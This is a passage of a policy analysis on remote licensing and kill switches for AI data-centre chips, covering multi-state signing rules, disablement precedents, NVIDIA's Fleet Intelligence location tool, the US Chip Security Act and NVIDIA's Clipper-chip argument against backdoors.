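Aarne and Petrie also want to use licences against "missing chips", which a government claims to have lost but may have moved to a secret data centre. Under the one-signature rule, that government could license the chips itself. A public log of licences would at least expose this to the other states. Preventing such licensing would require a second state's signature, which would bring back some of the power to shut down other countries' chips.

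Aarne and Petrie recommend the opposite threshold for new rules, under which every approving state must sign a firmware update. Both thresholds ensure that a restriction needs everyone's agreement, because signing a licence lets a chip run, while signing a new rule can restrict it. The drawback is that the state most tolerant of risk effectively decides how strict the rules can be.

If firmware expires after about three months, any one state in this arrangement could lock down every chip at the next expiry by refusing to sign a replacement. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could do this to disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority of approvers, or even just one, extend the life of the existing version.

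Letting one state sign an extension alone would allow a different kind of cheating. If all three states agreed on a stricter limit after a dangerous AI incident, one of them could secretly extend the old firmware and keep using it in its own data centres. Requiring two signatures would make this harder, but two states could then refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each state's key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers its signatures and won't approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

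The paper also discusses deciding new rules by vote, but a coalition could then pass a rule against a chip or AI model used mainly by one country. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to block such a rule. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, blocking it takes n − k + 1 votes, not n − k as the paper states. For example, if a rule needs four of five votes, one state's refusal still leaves the other four, so it takes two to block the rule.

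Some states might want to be able to threaten to disable other states' chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a "mutual veto" in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing, though they don't expect states to use it regularly. The veto would give countries that were falling behind some leverage to demand that the leaders slow down or share technology. This could stabilise a dangerous race, but states could also use it in trade negotiations by threatening to shut down chips that hospitals and laboratories rely on. The outcome would depend heavily on how good relations between the states already were.

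None of these signature rules works if one country can secretly change the device that checks the signatures. Under Petrie's 2024 design, for example, a US court could order NVIDIA to sign firmware containing a different set of regulators' keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor and put both in the same device, which would lock down if their outputs differed. They suggest that raising the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost, or by $1,500 for a $30,000 chip, would not rule out the idea. But a fault in either processor could also stop the chip.

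States could avoid much of this by agreeing only to verify how chips are used. If the laboratory refused to provide a report, other states would have to respond through diplomacy, sanctions or the courts. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement might also be more stable, because each side could respond quickly if the other cheated. The agreement would not by itself stop a dangerous training run.

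### Cases of deliberate disablement

There is little experience with AI chips to draw on, though manufacturers of other equipment have faced similar questions. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column on chip sovereignty, Sharma (2026) found no widely documented case of a company such as NVIDIA, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. CNN reported that some of it went to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked the harvesters remotely. CNN did not establish whether the dealer or the manufacturer had locked them. Either way, the justification was that the machines were stolen. The thieves had no way to appeal, and few people would think they deserved one.

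The John Deere case is the most favourable precedent for remote shutdown because the lawful holder and the people controlling the lock wanted the same thing, and the facts were clear. By contrast, a regulator that disables the laboratory's H100s is acting against the lawful owner, often on disputed evidence. The manufacturer's interests can also conflict with the owner's. John Deere spent years blocking independent repairs and threatening repair shops with legal action, according to the Polish news article *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026).

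The article is mainly about trains made by the Polish company Newag. In 2023, some of its Impuls trains repeatedly failed to run and displayed messages about supposed faults. A railway operator asked for help from Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers, and SPS, an independent workshop. They found code that immobilised a train if it stood idle for too many days. Other code used GPS to detect when a train was at an independent workshop and lock it there.

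Newag denies programming its trains to punish customers for using other workshops. If the hackers are right, a manufacturer decided on its own to disable equipment it had already sold, apparently to win repair work. The railway had no procedure for appealing against a lock disguised as a fault. It got its trains running again because the hackers worked out what the software was doing.

Poland's competition authority later opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. Newag sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in Warsaw for more than 6.4 million złoty, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition. It is seeking about 5.1 million more in Gdańsk, partly for damage to its reputation. Newag also argues that outsiders who interfere with train software could endanger passengers. That could be true of some repairs, but anyone trying to hide a lock could use the same argument.

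An AI chip could hide a commercial restriction in the same way and enforce it without any message from outside. The laboratory might see only that its H100s failed after an independent technician replaced a part. Disguised locks would be harder to excuse if every shutdown had to come with a truthful reason, like the error message in Petrie's design. Legal protection for researchers who examine the firmware would also make such locks easier to find.

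In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong had remote access for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory use that access to stop the bus or make it unusable. Nobody reported that Yutong had done so. The access came with an ordinary commercial product, and no Norwegian authority had a say in how Yutong might use it. In response, Ruter planned stricter security requirements for future purchases. China raised a similar concern about American equipment that year when it summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

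### Legal limits on the power to shut down chips

A law could list the only permitted reasons for refusing a licence, such as theft, smuggling or an unapproved training run above a set size. The regulator would have to renew every other licence, even if the owner was involved in a trade dispute or had published something embarrassing about the government. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could write such protections into national laws or constitutions and limit the system to genuine threats to international security. If the list ended with "or other national security reasons", the regulator could refuse a licence for almost any reason.

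The laboratory would also need notice of a refusal, with the evidence against it and enough time to reply. At present, owners may not know what would happen if they broke a chipmaker's rules. NVIDIA announced in late 2026 that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its location-checking tool, but it has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. In smuggling cases, notice would give the smuggler time to move the chips or save up licences. The law could allow a judge to approve a refusal without notice when the regulator shows that either is likely.

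Judicial review would have to be fast. If the laboratory's licences last a week and a court needs four weeks to hear its case, the chips will be idle for at least three weeks even if the laboratory wins. At the Nebius price used earlier, renting eight H100s for three weeks would cost about $18,000. Lawyers might cost a small laboratory more than that, so it might decide not to appeal. It would be better for the regulator to keep issuing short licences until the court decides, unless the regulator can convince a judge that waiting would be dangerous. The regulator would also need to compensate owners for wrongful shutdowns, because otherwise many of them wouldn't find it worthwhile to appeal.

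Foreign owners are harder to protect. A laboratory in Brazil might have to challenge an American shutdown in an American court, where much of the evidence could be secret. A treaty could give it access to an independent tribunal, but a ruling would restart the chips only if enough licence signers obeyed it. If the tribunal held its own key for signing temporary licences, its decisions would take effect immediately, but smugglers would have one more organisation to bribe or hack.

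Public reports could reveal patterns that are hard to see in individual appeals. A regulator could publish how many licences it refused, the legal reason for each refusal, how many chips stopped working and how often courts reversed its decisions. If most refusals affected companies from one country, or competitors of one politically connected firm, outsiders could ask why. The regulator could keep details of active investigations secret for a fixed period. Whistleblower protection would help insiders report cases where the published reason was false.

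*The Open-Weight Paradox* also recommends that governance mandates expire unless lawmakers renew them, so that rules written for one threat don't remain after it has passed. The chips would have to allow for this. If they still required a licence after the law expired, someone would have to keep signing licences, or the regulator would have to issue, before its mandate ended, firmware that removed the check. Petrie's security blocks couldn't receive such firmware, because their licence check is part of the circuit.

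The power should also apply only to specialised data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie would exclude personal communication devices from enforcement. FlexHEG's exemption for small clusters would let the laboratory continue its weather forecasts during a dispute about large training runs. A developer might try to evade the rules by linking thousands of gaming cards, and a regulator might then ask to put the licence check in those too. Lawmakers could require a new statute for that extension, so that the regulator couldn't add home computers to the system with a firmware update.

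## What chipmakers have built and what governments demand

No government is known to require a licence check in AI chips, and no chipmaker is known to sell a data-centre GPU that stops working without one. Chipmakers and lawmakers have got much further with the more modest goal of locating chips after export.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 1,000 AI chips and secretly sends 200 of them to China. A location check could show the US government that 200 chips are missing, and perhaps where they went. Officials could then investigate the company or refuse to let it buy more. The 200 chips would keep working, though, because disabling them would require a licence check or a similar mechanism.

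Mistakes also do less harm when a system only locates chips. If it wrongly places 100 chips in China, their owner has to answer some questions. If it also disabled those chips automatically, the owner would be unable to use them until someone corrected the error.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced its monitoring service in December 2025 as an optional way for data-centre operators to track their GPUs' temperature, power use and faults. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, which displays the whole fleet on a dashboard. NVIDIA said that the software could not change a GPU's configuration, and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

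By May 2026 the service, now named Fleet Intelligence, was free and generally available. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its *fleet intelligence agent* so that customers can check what it collects, and they can also have it write sample output to a local file. The documentation describes the agent's work as "Read-only operations, no system modifications" and says it uses less than 1% of the server's processor.

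Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation, much as the hospital did in the earlier example. An NVIDIA service checks each GPU's signed report every day, or whenever the customer asks. This works only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The laboratory's H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence can monitor their temperature but does not attest them, even though they can produce attestation reports.

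This gap matters much more for catching smugglers than for spotting overheated chips. The agent runs on a server that the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could alter what the server reports. A signature from the GPU would at least prove that the response came from a particular genuine chip.

NVIDIA's two posts about the service don't explain how it locates a chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses telemetry (the agent's readings) and the time messages take to cross the network. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about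 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. By the earlier formula, d = ct/2, an unexplained delay of 0.2 milliseconds adds 30 kilometres to the estimated distance.

A location estimate with an error of 32 kilometres can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of Singapore's data centres holds it. Even a perfect location would not show who is using the chip. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in other countries over the internet. Those chips can be in places where the US government allows them.

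### From an optional tool to a condition of business

Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Elsewhere the tool remained voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

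On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA went further, announcing that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing for AI. The tool would let these providers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. NVIDIA said it would also keep checking customers' sites in person. It gave no start date for the requirement.

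NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The single data centre in the earlier cost calculation is that large, and NVIDIA has said its own cloud service runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It is unclear from this figure how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States, or how many are new enough for attestation.

Wider coverage would bring more false alarms. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were switched off for repairs on a typical day, NVIDIA would have to account for 1,000 chips that had stopped reporting, and the Malaysian company's 200 would not stand out at first. NVIDIA would have reason to suspect those 200 only after they had gone without reporting for longer than a normal repair takes.

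NVIDIA can pressure customers to adopt the tool by declining to sell more chips to those who refuse, which doesn't require control over the chips they already have. It has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who would gladly adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval for GPUs. Like the incentives Petrie suggested for licensing firmware, this incentive has no effect on smugglers.

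### Whether the same connection could carry a shutdown command

The published agent only reads data, but NVIDIA could release a later version that also accepts commands and could make neoclouds install it. Some of the necessary software is already on the server. The agent takes many of its readings from DCGM, NVIDIA's toolkit for managing data-centre GPUs, and administrators can also use DCGM to lower a GPU's power limit or clock speed.

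The owner could block a shutdown command sent this way, like any other stop command. The Malaysian company's 200 chips would probably no longer have had the agent once they were moved out of the building. The command would work best on honest customers who had installed the agent as NVIDIA asked. A hacker who slipped a malicious version of the agent into NVIDIA's release process could therefore do more harm than NVIDIA could do to smugglers.

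Outsiders could settle part of the question with ordinary security work. They could rebuild the agent from its published source code and compare hashes. They could also find out what privileges the agent has on a server, record everything NVIDIA's service sends back to it, and repeat these checks for each new version.

None of this would show whether the GPU's own firmware can carry out a remote command. Finding out would take an independent audit of the secret firmware, and without one customers have to rely on NVIDIA's denial. NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to tell the truth, because the discovery of a hidden switch would severely damage its sales, but that doesn't prove the denial is true.

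Fleet Intelligence would be more useful to a future licensing scheme as a source of information than as a way to send commands. For the newer chips, it already provides daily evidence of each chip's identity and firmware, and a rough location, which a regulator would want to see before renewing a licence. The scheme would also need firmware that stops the chip when no licence arrives. NVIDIA would deliver that as a signed firmware update, and the agent wouldn't need to carry any commands.

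### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill is meant to detect and prevent smuggling to unauthorised countries and users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Three months later, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill.

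Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other the Secretary names. The rule would cover only data-centre products and would not apply to chips in the United States. It would take effect when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, so it would do little about smuggled chips already running in China.

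Despite its name, a chip security mechanism can be something outside the chip. The text lists regular audits at the customer's site, regular statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, and "ping-based" location checks, in which a trusted server measures signal delay. It also allows any other method that gives the Secretary enough confidence. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a Malaysian neocloud might need location checks, while an American company's data centre in London might only have to supply a signed statement.

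*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise ones, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The concern is realistic, since US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Supermicro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The alleged scheme involved dummy server shells, with the real hardware leaving after inspections.

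The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. If that were 31 December 2026, they would fall on these dates:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and a mechanism for each exported chip | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| Assessment of possible improvements | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
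| Any requirement to adopt those improvements | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman reports that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement and a year for the assessment of improvements, and attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure. The Secretary could act before the deadlines. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they burdened American competitiveness too much and several other conditions were met.

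The duty to report missing chips weakened between March and June. In the committee's version, the final rule "includes" a requirement to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. In the June text, the rule "may include" one. Both versions would give companies reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, which should spare BIS many reports about chips that are only switched off. But if the Secretary left the requirement out, as the June text allows, the Malaysian company's supplier could notice that 200 chips had stopped responding and have no obligation under the Act to report them.

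The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more full-time staff at BIS and cost the agency $12 million through 2031. That is a small sum, but it excludes what companies would spend to build and run the mechanisms.

### Whether the Act rules out a kill switch

The June text does not require a way to disable chips. It says that nothing in it may be construed to "direct the Secretary" to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing here would mean restricting a chip to a permitted area). An operating licence would also be a mechanism of this kind.

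But a law that doesn't direct an official to do something doesn't necessarily forbid it. The text lets the Secretary study methods for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, a phrase broad enough to include licensing. The Secretary may later require any improved mechanisms the study identifies. Another clause leaves existing export-control powers untouched, so BIS might try to make a shutdown mechanism a condition of an export licence.

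A chipmaker that challenged such a condition would have a reasonable case. It could argue that Congress wanted a system for verifying locations and named kill switches to keep them out of it. The Secretary could reply that Congress could have written "the Secretary may not" but chose weaker words. Lawmakers who want to exclude kill switches could avoid leaving the question to a court by replacing the clause with a plain prohibition.

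The clause also rules out any instruction to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip's hardware. The basic requirement must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act passes. Petrie's security blocks would meet neither condition. Fleet Intelligence might count as a ping-based location check, if the Secretary found it secure enough.

### The defence bill

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the defence bill. Maggie Eastland, a journalist who spoke to people familiar with the negotiations, reports that House and Senate leaders had already approved this and only Scott's agreement was still needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. In 2025 a lobbying effort led by NVIDIA and supported by the White House got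 a different chip bill removed from that year's defence bill, but the new bills had already got past the stage of negotiations at which bills are usually removed.

Negotiators had not yet released the final text. Eastland's sources said the bills had undergone "minimal changes", but even a small edit can alter a duty, as when "includes" became "may include". The June text is therefore a good guide to the Act's general approach but an unreliable guide to its exact duties.

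### The industry's objection

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. The sponsors had said since the bill's introduction that the necessary technology already existed. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, he said they had responded in technical discussions with "yes, of course we can do it" but never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

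NVIDIA has since undermined much of the objection that locating chips is infeasible by requiring foreign cloud providers to install a location tool. The Act also accepts audits and signed statements, which need no new technology.

NVIDIA has shown that it can monitor chips whose owners cooperate, but it hasn't publicly shown how well its tool works against an owner who tampers with the server, which is the kind of owner the Act is meant to catch. According to Infobae, CSET found in September that signal-based location checks were the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. They may well be harder to evade than audits that a company can prepare for, but that doesn't establish how often a determined smuggler would succeed.

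The sponsors also argued that location checks could benefit honest buyers. *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original text from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, includes a finding that better detection of smuggling may allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries. The June text keeps part of this idea by requiring the Secretary's report to include any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that have the mechanisms. It doesn't require anyone to relax the controls, so a Malaysian buyer might accept the tracking and still wait just as long for its chips.

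### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. The bill would turn part of the 2024 proposal into law and do what the Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause avoids.

The plan is only an outline so far, and it does not define "connecting". If a chip had to verify its licence only before joining a network, a smuggler could keep it offline and never need a licence. If it needed a licence to compute at all, disconnecting it would only delay the shutdown, as in Petrie's designs. The outline also does not say how long licences would last, who would sign them, or whether the rule would cover chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act exempts.

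Licensing would need far more administration than the Chip Security Act would. One million chips on weekly licences would need 52 million renewals a year. Ten extra officials could not review these individually, so software would have to approve almost all of them and the officials would look only at suspicious cases. That software would become one of the most valuable targets for attackers in the system.

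Foster's party will have more influence when he introduces the bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, including at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Foster says the scandal over NVIDIA's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for alleged smuggling, has made his colleagues more supportive of verifying where chips are. Members who support locating chips may not support disabling them. The bill would also need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

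### China's accusation and NVIDIA's reply

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the regulator accused NVIDIA of building in kill switches and extensive tracking functions, and said that American AI experts had revealed these capabilities.

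American experts had published proposals for tracking and disabling chips, and the Chip Security Act was before Congress. Neither fact shows that the H20 contained such functions, and press accounts of the summons include no technical evidence that it did. China's suspicion was still understandable, because it couldn't inspect all of NVIDIA's firmware and American politicians were openly discussing what to add to exported chips.

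NVIDIA answered in August with a post in English and Chinese titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied the Chinese government's accusation and urged American politicians not to require the controls that China had accused it of including. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA called such controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

The post lists systems that use NVIDIA's GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles. A kill switch in all of these would be alarming, but the proposals described here are for data-centre chips, so most of the examples don't apply. A hospital that rents H100s to read brain scans would have been a better example.

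NVIDIA also rejects comparisons with phone features such as remote wipe, which it says are optional and under the user's control. It prefers software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence met this standard in December 2025, when it was entirely optional. A neocloud that has to install it to do business with NVIDIA still knows about it, but consents less freely. The tool is still far from a kill switch because it only reads data from the chips and cannot control them.

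### How well the Clipper comparison fits

NVIDIA bases its main historical argument on the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US National Security Agency designed and the government announced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt the phone's calls.

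To make this possible, each call included a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving phone checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. On average, one random block in 65,536 (2^16) would pass, so users could find a false one and make encrypted calls that the police couldn't read. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

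Blaze discovered that Clipper's users could escape the government's control, much as an owner would by defeating the licence check on a smuggled H100. This is closer to the opposite of the problem NVIDIA cites Clipper to illustrate, a backdoor that endangered its users.

Clipper was not a secret either. Its encryption algorithm was classified, but buyers knew that the government kept copies of the keys. In this respect it was more like an openly announced licence scheme than like the hidden switch China suspected. The three differ more in what can go wrong:

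| | Clipper | Hidden kill switch | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner know about it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What can someone with stolen keys do? | Decrypt intercepted calls | Stop other people's chips | Run smuggled chips |
| What happens if the authority loses its keys? | Police lose access, but phones still work | Chips still work | Chips stop when their licences run out |
| What happens if a user defeats it? | Police can't read the calls | Nobody can stop the chip remotely | The chip runs without permission |

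The last column assumes the stolen key signs only licences. If the same key also signed policies, the thief could stop other people's chips as well.

NVIDIA's warning about secret backdoors applies fully to a hidden kill switch but hardly at all to a public licence scheme. Stolen Clipper keys could have exposed phone calls, but a stolen licence key would not expose a hospital's patient records, because it doesn't decrypt anything. Licences are less reliable than Clipper, though, because a Clipper phone would have kept working even if both agencies holding the keys had stopped operating.

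The argument about single points of failure applies to any scheme with one signing key. Regulators could address it by requiring signatures from several organisations. Clipper's designers tried something similar by dividing each key between two agencies of the same government, but this did not persuade the public.

NVIDIA also calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw. That objection is fair for Petrie's security blocks, which no update can change, but less convincing for licensing firmware, which NVIDIA could correct or remove with a signed update.

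The post compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake, which describes a stop command quite well. An expiring licence is more like a car that needs a new code from the dealership every week. Some drivers would like this even less, because the car would also stop if the dealership went out of business.
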